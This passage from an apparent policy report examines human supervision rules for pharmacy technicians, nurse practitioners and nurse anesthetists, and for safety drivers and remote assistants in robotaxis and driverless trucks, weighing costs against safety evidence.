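California sets a minimum staffing level as well as a maximum. A 2023 law, the Stop Dangerous Pharmacies Act, requires chain pharmacies to have at least one clerk or technician dedicated to pharmacy work, according to Hinshaw's *California Expands "No Pharmacist Left Alone" Pharmacy Staffing Requirements*. The law makes exceptions for quiet pharmacies and for early and late hours, and the pharmacist on duty can waive the rule in writing. The rule protects pharmacists from working alone by requiring an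 additional worker whom the employer might have preferred not to pay.

Broughel and Yatsyshina argue that there is little or no academic evidence that mandatory technician-to-pharmacist ratios protect the public, and that states without them do not appear less safe. The evidence offered in defense of ratios is weak. In a project for technicians described in Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Technician Regulation*, 18 percent of participants had encountered an error that they blamed on too many technicians per pharmacist. The participants were volunteers who judged the cause themselves, and 36 percent did not know whether their state had a ratio.

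But the case against ratios lacks the same evidence. Broughel and Yatsyshina cite no comparison of error rates before and after a state changed its limit, and many errors never enter any public record. As with train crews, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, and most states have now put it on those who want to keep a limit.

Opponents of ratios also say that the ratios protect pharmacists' jobs. This is partly true, and in California some opponents of a higher limit said they feared that chains would replace pharmacists with technicians. In the hypothetical pharmacy, with one technician per pharmacist, filling 30 prescriptions an hour takes two pharmacists and two technicians, at $170 an hour. With three technicians per pharmacist, it takes one pharmacist and three technicians, at $125. The pharmacy saves 26 percent and one pharmacist loses a job, but every prescription still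 gets a two-minute check. A ratio can therefore protect jobs without protecting patients, who are worse off only when the pharmacy adds more work than the remaining pharmacist can check.

Hospitals say they use the time saved to give pharmacists more clinical work. Kaiser told the board that it was adding pharmacists, for example to oversee antibiotic use. Drugstore chains have less reason to do the same because they earn most of their pharmacy income from filling prescriptions.

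Pharmacists who have as much time as before can still lose authority. California's board has found cases in which pharmacists wanted to dispense a drug but the company's software prevented them. The board accepts AI as an aid but says it must not replace a pharmacist's clinical judgment.

Better evidence on ratios may come from California. Its community pharmacies must now report every medication error that reaches a patient, within 14 days of discovering it. The reports are confidential, but the board may publish summaries without names. If the reports record how many technicians were on duty, researchers could test whether errors rise as pharmacies move from one technician per pharmacist toward three.

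## Physicians who supervise nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists

Two American rules require physicians to oversee highly trained nurses. Many states require this oversight for nurse practitioners, who hold graduate degrees, diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, throughout their careers. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, requires a physician to supervise nurse anesthetists in participating hospitals and surgery centers. Both rules have weakened, and the physician's work has passed to lower-paid nurses rather than to machines.

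### State laws on nurse practitioners

*State Practice Environment*, a map from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, sorts state laws into three groups. Under full practice authority, nurse practitioners treat patients and prescribe under the authority of the state nursing board alone. Reduced practice usually requires a career-long agreement with another health provider, typically a physician. Restricted practice requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management.

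In July 2026, nurse practitioners had full practice authority in 27 states and Washington, D.C., according to *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026). Fewer than 20 states granted it in 2010. Wisconsin's new law took effect on September 1, which should bring the number of states to 28.

Many of these states still require a period of supervised practice first. It lasts 750 hours in Colorado, 2,080 in Minnesota and 3,600 in New York, according to Phillips's (2026) survey of state laws, *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update*. New York's nurses are unlikely to need nearly five times as much supervision as Colorado's, so the numbers probably reflect bargaining more than evidence.

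Wisconsin's governor vetoed bills in 2022 and 2024 that would have let advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs) practice without physicians. He signed a version in 2025 after legislators lengthened the supervised period, limited some pain treatments and restricted the titles nurses may use. The state medical society had opposed the earlier bills but was neutral on this one, according to *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026). To practice independently, a nurse now needs 3,840 hours as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist available for consultation.

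Even after a state repeals its requirement that nurse practitioners work with a physician, Medicare pays for their services only if they collaborate with one. Lawyers are unsure whether Wisconsin's independent nurses will qualify for payment. Hospitals and other employers may also keep requiring an agreement with a physician.

### What a collaboration agreement buys

Where the mandate remains, the physician may have little involvement in patients' care. Missouri has required the physician to review at least 10 percent of the nurse's charts every two weeks, and its rules have let the physician work up to 75 miles away. Companies match nurse practitioners with collaborating physicians for a monthly fee, commonly several hundred dollars to a little over $1,000. State officials and nursing groups told Phillips that high fees and a shortage of rural physicians were among the main obstacles to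 completing supervised practice.

Suppose a nurse practitioner sees 300 patients a month and pays a physician $800 to review 10 percent of the charts. At three minutes each, the 30 charts take an hour and a half, so the physician earns about $530 an hour. This review does little to protect an individual patient, because a random sample has a one in ten chance of including any single mistake, and the physician reads the chart after the patient has gone home. It can reveal a bad habit, because a mistake that the nurse makes in ten charts has a 65 percent chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

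The agreement is more useful if the nurse phones the physician about difficult cases. But nurses with full practice authority can also ask a colleague or refer the patient, and many work in clinics with plenty of physicians. AANP found in a research note that the use and enforcement of agreements vary. Some nurses in states that mandate agreements get less supervision than nurses elsewhere, so comparing patients' outcomes between states with and without a mandate is a poor test of supervision.

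### The governors' opt-out for anesthesia

Medicare's rule on nurse anesthetists allows the surgeon performing the operation to supervise them, instead of an anesthesiologist, a physician who specializes in anesthesia. In many small rural hospitals nobody else is available, so the supervisor has little anesthesia training and is focused on the surgery.

In January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office, the Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, published a rule that ended the federal supervision requirement and left the matter to the states. In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), the agency reported no compelling evidence that requiring supervision nationwide improved outcomes. It had kept the requirement in 1992 partly because there were no definitive studies, and it acknowledged that there were still none in 2001.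 When commenters asked what had changed, it answered that it now considered a special federal rule unnecessary.

The agency also noted that deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000, which it attributed largely to better monitoring and practice guidelines. Technology made anesthesia so safe that any benefit from physician supervision became very hard to detect, although it did not replace the supervising physician.

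The Bush administration delayed the rule, and AORN's *HHS Restores Physician Supervision Rule for CRNAs* describes the delay as a victory for the anesthesiologists' lobbying. In November 2001 the agency, by then renamed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), restored the requirement but let any governor opt out. The governor must consult the state's boards of medicine and nursing and attest that opting out is consistent with state law and in the citizens' best interests. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (CMS, 2001) says the agency will accept the governor's letter "on face value". The governor does not have to show anything about safety, whereas a railroad that wants to run a train with one person has to show that this would be as safe as using two.

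The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026) lists 27 states and Guam as having opted out of the physician supervision requirement by July 2026. Fourteen states opted out by 2005, only three in the next 14 years, and ten since March 2020. Utah's and Wyoming's opt-outs cover only small or rural hospitals. Vermont and Ohio were the latest, both in July, and the count was still 27 in September, according to Becker's ASC's *The 27 states where CRNAs don't need physician supervision* (2026).

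It is unclear how much an opt-out changes, because state law and hospital policy still apply. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA, 2026) calls the policy a "failed experiment" and argues that nearly all states require supervision or other oversight anyway. AANA counts 45 states with no "supervision" requirement in their nursing or medical laws, but only 33 when it includes requirements for "direction" and hospital licensing rules. Much of the disagreement is therefore over what counts as supervision. Ohio changed its law in June from supervision to a collaboration model, and its governor opted out of the federal rule a month later (Becker's ASC, *Another state opts out of federal CRNA supervision requirements*).

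### One physician, four operating rooms

Medicare has a separate payment option called medical direction, under which an anesthesiologist can oversee up to four operations at once. AANA's *Supervision and medical direction made simple* traces it to a 1982 effort to stop anesthesiologists from billing for work they had not done. The regulation, reprinted in FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*, sets seven conditions for each patient. The physician must:

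- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anesthesia plan
- take part in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them where applicable
- make sure a qualified person does the rest
- check on the patient frequently
- stay physically present and available for emergencies
- provide the care needed afterward

One physician cannot always do all this in four rooms. If four operations are due to start at 7:30 and the physician spends 15 minutes putting each patient under, the last one starts 45 minutes late. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) used a year of records from one large hospital to estimate how often a physician would be needed in two places at once. This would have happened on 35 percent of days with two rooms per physician and on 99 percent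 with three. Hospitals can stagger start times or have a colleague step in. Otherwise they must delay surgery or start without the physician, who is also responsible for documenting that the conditions were met.

Medicare pays the directing physician half of the normal fee for each case, according to CMS, so directing two rooms pays the same as working alone in one, and directing four pays double. Medicare does not forbid a fifth room, but above four the payment drops to three "base units" for every case, plus one if the physician was present at the start, according to Medicare manual text posted by ASA. A two-hour operation might be worth 13 units, five for its complexity and eight for time. Directing four of these at once earns the physician 26 units, but supervising five earns at most 20.

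Hospitals and anesthesia practices have a strong reason to have each anesthesiologist supervise the full four nurse anesthetists. The table is based on assumed annual pay and benefits of $500,000 for an anesthesiologist and $250,000 for a nurse anesthetist.

| Staffing | Yearly cost per room |
|---|---|
| Anesthesiologist alone | $500,000 |
| Anesthesiologist directing two nurses | $500,000 |
| Anesthesiologist directing three nurses | $416,667 |
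| Anesthesiologist directing four nurses | $375,000 |
| Nurse anesthetist alone | $250,000 |

When one physician supervises nurse anesthetists in two operating rooms, the cost of supervision cancels out what the hospital saves by hiring nurses. Even when the physician covers four rooms, removing the physician would cut staffing costs by a third. Anesthesia Facts' *Efficiency Driven Anesthesia Modeling* (2022), an advocacy paper, argues for removing the directing physicians because they provide no direct care. That is an exaggeration if the physicians do what Medicare requires when patients go under anesthesia and wake up. Removing them would save Medicare nothing, since it pays the same total fee whether a nurse works alone or splits the fee with a physician.

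The main study of anesthesiologists covering overlapping operations suggests that four at a time may be too many. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) compared matched patients who had major inpatient surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. When the anesthesiologist covered an average of more than one and up to two operations at a time, 5.06 percent of patients died or had a major complication, compared with 5.75 percent when the average was more than three and up to four.

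That is one more patient harmed in about every 145. If a room handles 750 operations a year, going from two rooms per physician to four saves about $167 per operation, or $24,000 for each additional patient harmed. Treating a serious surgical complication can easily cost more than that. This comparison holds only if the extra rooms caused the difference, which matching cannot prove. One of the study's authors called for others to replicate it (University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*).

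### The outcome studies

The Health Care Financing Administration considered running its own study of supervision before it issued the January 2001 rule, but decided it was not feasible. Its supervision requirement covered every patient in participating hospitals, so there were no unsupervised cases to compare. Anesthesia deaths are also so rare, at one per 250,000, that a study would need about 6 million patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk.

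The anesthesiologists rely most on *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (Silber and colleagues, 2000), which the American Board of Anesthesiology helped to fund. The researchers used billing records for about 217,000 elderly Medicare patients who had general or orthopedic surgery in Pennsylvania from 1991 to 1994. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found 2.5 more deaths within 30 days per 1,000 patients when no anesthesiologist had directed the care, and 6.9 more per 1,000 among patients with complications.

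The Health Care Financing Administration's most serious objection was that the study did not test supervision. Both groups included nurses supervised by physicians, and the groups differed in whether the physician was an anesthesiologist. The researchers also counted deaths from any cause and relied on billing data that may have contained errors.

The effect is also suspiciously large. An extra 2.5 deaths per 1,000 is hundreds of times the rate of deaths attributed to anesthesia. Silber and colleagues could answer that anesthesiologists also prevent deaths from surgical complications, which are not counted as anesthesia deaths. Complications were equally common in both groups, which fits both that explanation and the possibility that hospitals with more anesthesiologists are better at rescuing patients for other reasons. The agency's estimate of the added risk, about three or four deaths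 per 10 million, was probably too low, because it assumed that an anesthesiologist could prevent only anesthesia deaths.

ASA's *Outcomes Research* (2021) calls the study a gold standard and claims that anesthesiologists "prevented" almost seven deaths per 1,000 complicated cases. Billing records can show an association of that size, but they can't show that the anesthesiologists prevented the deaths.

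Nurse anesthetists prefer Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, which their association funded. It used Medicare data from 1999 to 2005 to compare the 14 states that had opted out by then with the rest. Deaths in the hospital and complications did not rise after states opted out. This study addresses the policy question more directly, but opting out may not have changed much in the operating room, because the share of surgery that nurses handled without an anesthesiologist grew by only a few percentage points, much as it did in other states. Researchers also cannot tell from billing codes whether an anesthesiologist was helping informally.

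Lewis and colleagues (2014) reviewed this literature in *Physician anaesthetists versus non-physician providers of anaesthesia for surgical patients*, written for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They found no randomized trials and six observational studies, with more than 1.5 million patients in total, and concluded that the evidence could not establish whether either kind of provider was better. In 2001, CMS said that a federal research agency would compare outcomes in states that opted out with those in other states. AANA reports that, as far as it knows, the agency has never started the comparison.

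In 2016 the Veterans Health Administration decided to let nurse practitioners practice independently in its hospitals. The best-designed study, *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen 2022), compared nurse practitioners with physicians in 44 of the agency's emergency departments. A patient's chance of seeing a nurse practitioner depended on how many were on duty when the patient arrived. This is close to random assignment, provided that patients who arrive when more are on duty are otherwise similar to those who arrive when fewer are. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11 percent longer than physicians did, their care cost 7 percent more, and their patients had 20 percent more preventable hospitalizations within 30 days. The extra cost outweighed the savings from paying nurse practitioners about half as much as physicians.

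These results seriously undermine the claim that nurse practitioners are as good as physicians in every setting. The gap may be small in a clinic that treats sore throats and high blood pressure, though, because emergency departments see unusually difficult cases and the gap was wider for sicker patients. The study compared nurse practitioners with physicians, not supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones, so it supports having a physician see the sickest patients but is not evidence that reviewing a tenth of the charts would have helped.

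### Shortages, federal money and the pandemic

Many states suspended their supervision rules in 2020 so that nurses could treat more patients. In *APRN Legislative Updates*, a talk for the national council of nursing boards, Livanos (2026) cites a study of 27 states that found no rise in disciplinary cases against advanced practice nurses. Livanos treats this as evidence that the restrictions do not protect patients, but it is weak evidence because boards mostly act on complaints, often years later, and many medical mistakes never lead to a complaint.

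For six years, New Jersey suspended its requirement that advanced practice nurses have agreements with physicians. When the outgoing governor ended the suspension in January 2026, about 17,000 nurses had 30 days to comply with the old rules, according to the State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 13* (2026). Governor Mikie Sherrill extended the waiver until April and signed a permanent law on March 30, citing staff shortages and costs (State of New Jersey, 2026). The original bill would have freed nurses from physician agreements after 24 months or 2,400 hours of practice. The law requires more than 5,000 hours, covers only primary and behavioral health care, and omits anesthesia, which the original bill included, according to Brach Eichler's *Governor Sherrill Signs Law Granting Independent Practice Authority* (2026).

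A $50 billion federal rural health program created under President Trump has added pressure by scoring states partly on their nurse practitioner laws. New Jersey and Tennessee received funds for promising full practice authority, and New Jersey could lose its share if it does not grant that authority by the end of 2027. Its new law may be too narrow to qualify. According to Livanos, supporters in other states now warn legislators that tightening the rules could cost their states rural funding.

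States also compete for nurses. Farhat (2026), in *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training*, reports that strict rules prompt some nurses to move across state lines. This competition puts less pressure on states than competition for shipowners or people signing documents, who can choose a more lenient jurisdiction without leaving home, because a nurse has to relocate.

Private and public payers save money on care from nurse practitioners because most states pay them 75 to 85 percent of the physician's rate for the same service. Medicare pays 85 percent when the nurse practitioner bills, but it pays the full rate if a physician in the office supervises and the visit meets other conditions. A practice can therefore earn about 18 percent more for such a visit by keeping a supervisor. This gives physicians who own practices a financial reason to defend supervision, in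 addition to any concern for safety.

Medical associations have still blocked some of these changes. Mississippi's governor declined to opt out of the anesthesia rule in 2019 after physicians' groups lobbied him, according to the American Medical Association newsletter *Sept. 20, 2019* (2019). In Missouri, a 2026 bill would have required a physician to remain "actively involved" in every patient's care, but it had not received a hearing a few weeks before the session ended. By then, a bill to end collaboration agreements had cleared a committee. More often, as in Wisconsin and New Jersey, physicians have obtained longer supervised periods and exceptions for particular specialties.

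### Replacement by a cheaper human

When a nurse replaces a physician, someone can still be held accountable. A nursing board can suspend an independent nurse's license, and Wisconsin requires these nurses to carry malpractice coverage and pay into a state fund for injured patients. Legislators could therefore concentrate on safety and access. If a machine had replaced the physician, they would also have had to decide who was responsible for its mistakes.

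Nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists could also campaign for themselves. On the railroads, workers defended the mandate against employers, but here two professions claimed the same work, and hospitals often sided with the cheaper one. When Colorado's anesthesiologists and medical society challenged the governor's opt-out in court, the state hospital association supported the opt-out through three rounds of litigation, according to AHA's *CO Supreme Court upholds governor's opt out CRNA supervision* (2015). Patients heard from trained professionals on both sides, which made it harder for physicians to present the dispute as safety against profit.

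Nurses who can work without physician supervision are more valuable and can ask for higher pay, which also limits how much hospitals save. By contrast, the price of a machine can keep falling, which would increase the pressure to remove its human supervisor over time.

Nurses differ a great deal in how well they perform. Chan and Chen estimated that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. A hospital can therefore give its best nurses independence and supervise the others. It could not separate identical copies of a machine this way, because they would all have the same weaknesses, although correcting one could correct them all.

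## Safety drivers in robotaxis and autonomous trucks

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving vehicle, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. Supervising physicians and pharmacists check the work of other people. A safety driver checks a machine, and the company developing it usually wants to do without the driver as soon as it can. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has already done so on a large scale. On September 1, 2026, it was running commercial driverless service in 13 US metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

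### The safety driver's task

In 2012 California's legislature required every self-driving test car to have someone in the driver's seat, monitoring it and able to take over immediately. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the detailed rules in 2014. Test drivers had to take a defensive driving course, and companies had to register each car and driver and carry $5 million in insurance, according to Autoblog (2014). The safety justification was strong because nobody had yet shown that software could handle city traffic. The rule also suited a traffic code written for cars with drivers whom the police could stop and fine.

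Safety drivers find it harder to keep watching the software as it improves. In 2023 Waymo reported that its test cars in California drove about 17,000 miles for each time the driver or the software ended automated driving. At 25 miles an hour, that is 680 hours, or 17 forty-hour weeks. Google had seen the problem a decade earlier, when it let employees commute in prototypes that drove themselves on highways. Cameras in the cars recorded employees using their phones, and one fell asleep. Google dropped that product and decided to build a car that needed no supervision.

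### California's steps to driverless service

The California DMV's first rules for driverless cars were approved in February 2018, and it began approving applications that April, according to the agency's timeline. The rules required a driverless car to have a communication link to a remote operator (CalChamber, *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). In April 2026, the state tightened these rules and opened them to heavy trucks. A company now goes through three stages.

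| Stage | Human in the vehicle | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained safety driver | Trials under controlled conditions, $5 million in insurance and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | None required | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) and a safety case that also covers remote staff |
| Deployment | None required | The same mileage again without a driver, and a safety case |

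A company can't charge passengers during testing. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules didn't change the commission's requirements, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement for cars is weak evidence of safety. American drivers average roughly one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles. A car with that crash rate would have an 85 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a car with twice that rate would still have a 72 percent chance.

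More therefore depends on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The DMV reviews it and may consult outside experts. This standard is looser than one requiring an equivalent level of safety, because it does not explicitly require the company to show that the software drives as well as a person. But the company still carries the burden of proof, since it must argue that the system is safe before it removes the driver.

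### States that never required a driver

Texas required much less of companies. Its 2017 law let cars drive with nobody on board if they had insurance, a recording device and software able to obey traffic laws, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. It also made the owner of the driving system the legal operator, so that police would still have someone to cite. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service, but it does not require a period of testing with a driver first.

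California's framework is more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states, according to Carrier Atlas. Companies have moved to avoid it. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person monitored each car. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them.

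### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that she had looked away for about a third of the trip and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road.

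The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency. The previous fall, Uber had cut the employees in each car from two to one. Uber said the second employee had only handled data, but a colleague in the next seat might have objected to the driver's use of a phone.

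Most of the blame fell on Vasquez, the last human operator left in the system, as Rasmussen's model predicts. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

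Uber stopped testing in Arizona, and when it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car. Two years later it sold its self-driving business to Aurora, another developer. The death did little to strengthen the requirement for a driver, since a crash in which the human failed to watch was also an argument for software that needed no human supervision. California began accepting driverless applications on schedule two weeks after the crash, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020.

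### The Cruise crash, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver would probably have stayed stopped after running someone over, so this is a better example than the Tempe crash of how a person on board can help.

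Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still let it test with safety drivers. The DMV said Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging, and Cruise disputed this. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The suspension brought safety drivers back only at Cruise, and Waymo kept its permits. The 2026 rules give the DMV milder options than suspension, such as limits on fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can also report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that an ordinary fine would matter much to a big company (ABC7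 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The threat to a permit matters more. In that sense, Cruise was held to account more directly than Uber, because it had no employee at the wheel to take the blame.

### Waymo's crash record

The best safety evidence comes from Waymo. In 2025 a team at the company led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison of Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and on the same kinds of road. The team adjusted for minor injuries that people never report. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

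The researchers had a stake in the result, but companies must report their crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the older cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of recent car models, and still found about 90 percent fewer injury claims. The 85 percent figure is based on a few serious crashes, so the true reduction could be noticeably larger or smaller, but the figure would have to be far off for human drivers to be safer.

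Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles of driving to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, as Koopman has long argued. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. In February 2026 Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, and at that rate it would cover the distance in a little over a year. The equivalent test for one-pilot airliners would take about a century. In practice Waymo's death count will be harder to interpret, because other drivers have already caused fatal crashes that involved its cars.

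None of this applies to other companies. US senators have questioned the safety statistics for Tesla's driver-assistance software because Tesla counts a crash only if the software was on in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

### Remote assistance

Waymo's record also reflects the work of people who help its cars remotely. The California DMV distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and needs a special permit. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, for example by telling it that it may go around a parked truck, but leaves the driving to the software.

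Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's remote staff as assistants who respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. The car can reject their advice. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo said in February that this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 miles an hour.

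That February, Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines. If each was paid $25 an hour, they would cost about 60 cents per car per hour, compared with perhaps $20 for a driver. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that Cruise had needed about 1.5 support workers per car. That figure seems to include all its operations staff, since Cruise said one remote assistant could handle 15 to 20 cars.

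Companies still don't disclose how often their cars need help. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven of them in 2026, and all refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The rate can't be calculated from staffing numbers alone. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, a little under two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. If a request takes 30 seconds, the cars average one request about every six miles if the staff are busy half the time, or about every 28 miles if they are busy a tenth of the time.

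Markey's staff worry about slow connections. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from US centers and 250 from abroad. A car going 30 miles an hour travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a lot for remote driving but much less for advice to a stopped car. Bad advice is probably the bigger risk. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car's software did not catch the mistake.

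One person can cover 43 cars only if few of them need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and stalled Waymo cars blocked streets. If 700 cars needed help at the same time and each request took a minute, 70 people would need ten minutes to help them all. Waymo cars caused another jam on July 4, 2026, when fireworks and heavy traffic disrupted them and drained some of their batteries. California now requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The rules set response times but let companies decide how many people they need to meet them.

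### Heavy trucks in California

Drivers account for a large part of the cost of trucking. If a truck costs $2.25 a mile to run and the driver's pay and benefits make up $1 of that, which is close to industry estimates, removing the driver would cut the cost by 44 percent. That is a larger share than for an airline pilot or a train conductor. Federal rules also limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break, so a driverless truck could cover far more miles in a day.

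California's DMV barred driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds from the state's roads, but the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, wanted a statute that the DMV could not relax. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck, by 69 votes to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to regulate the trucks, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The DMV used that authority to lift its ban in 2026.

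California's new rules require a truck company to complete a million test miles before deployment, half of them with a driver, but up to 400,000 can come from other states (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). At $1 a mile, a safety driver for the first half million miles costs about $500,000, which is little for a company developing autonomous trucks. The DMV still excludes household movers, oversize loads and tankers of bulk liquid. Driverless trucks must keep to approved routes and mostly stay off residential streets.

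Teamsters California sued on August 5, 2026, and days later the DMV issued the first truck testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union accuses the DMV of skipping a required study of the economic effects and giving too little weight to other road users' safety, according to *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. If the union wins on the first point, the DMV could presumably do the study and adopt the same rules again, so the suit may delay driverless trucks more than prevent them.

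News reports differ on how many jobs the Teamsters union thinks are at risk. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives about 400,000, while *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026) gives 200,000. California has roughly 200,000 heavy truck drivers, so the higher figure must include other jobs.

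For now, autonomous trucks in California carry safety drivers. Kodiak began hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles in September with a safety driver at the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026).

### The observer in Aurora's cab

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 (Barros, 2025, *Aurora’s driverless trucks begin customer deliveries in Texas*). Texas did not require Aurora to put a person back in the cab, but within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for someone in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said the observer would not drive and was not needed for safety.

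PACCAR was understandably cautious. A fatal crash would have damaged its reputation and perhaps brought lawsuits, while most of the savings from an empty cab would have gone to Aurora and its customers. Even an observer who never drives costs money, so Aurora had a good reason to find a more willing manufacturer.

In July 2026 Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks, built on International's vehicles, that can run with no observer, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. PACCAR and Volvo had not yet approved this for their own trucks. Aurora's partner Roush aims to be fitting out trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Kodiak said in September that its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93 percent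 complete and that it would start running them by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

There is far less safety evidence for driverless trucks than for robotaxis. Aurora's system had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. Large trucks are in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles, and Aurora's total is less than 1 percent of that distance.

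### Attempts to require a human on board

Some cities want people back in robotaxis. A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require a human "safety monitor" in each car, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). At about $16 an hour, the monitor would cost most of what a driver does, so few companies would operate there. Like Vasquez, the monitor would also have the problem of watching a machine that almost never needs help.

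The November 9 version of a bill in Washington, D.C., would let the city's regulator set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold a driver's license (Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). It would also cap each company at 200 vehicles and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. A ratio would protect the public from overstretched staff at much lower cost than a monitor in every car, but the regulator would need figures on requests for help, which companies have refused to publish.

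Organized drivers have had more success in Massachusetts. The governor's office dropped a provision legalizing driverless ride services from an economic development bill after pressure from labor groups, including a new union representing more than 70,000 app-based drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In other states, most rideshare drivers are independent contractors with no right to bargain collectively, which helps explain why they have organized so little resistance to robotaxis.

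### Bills in Congress

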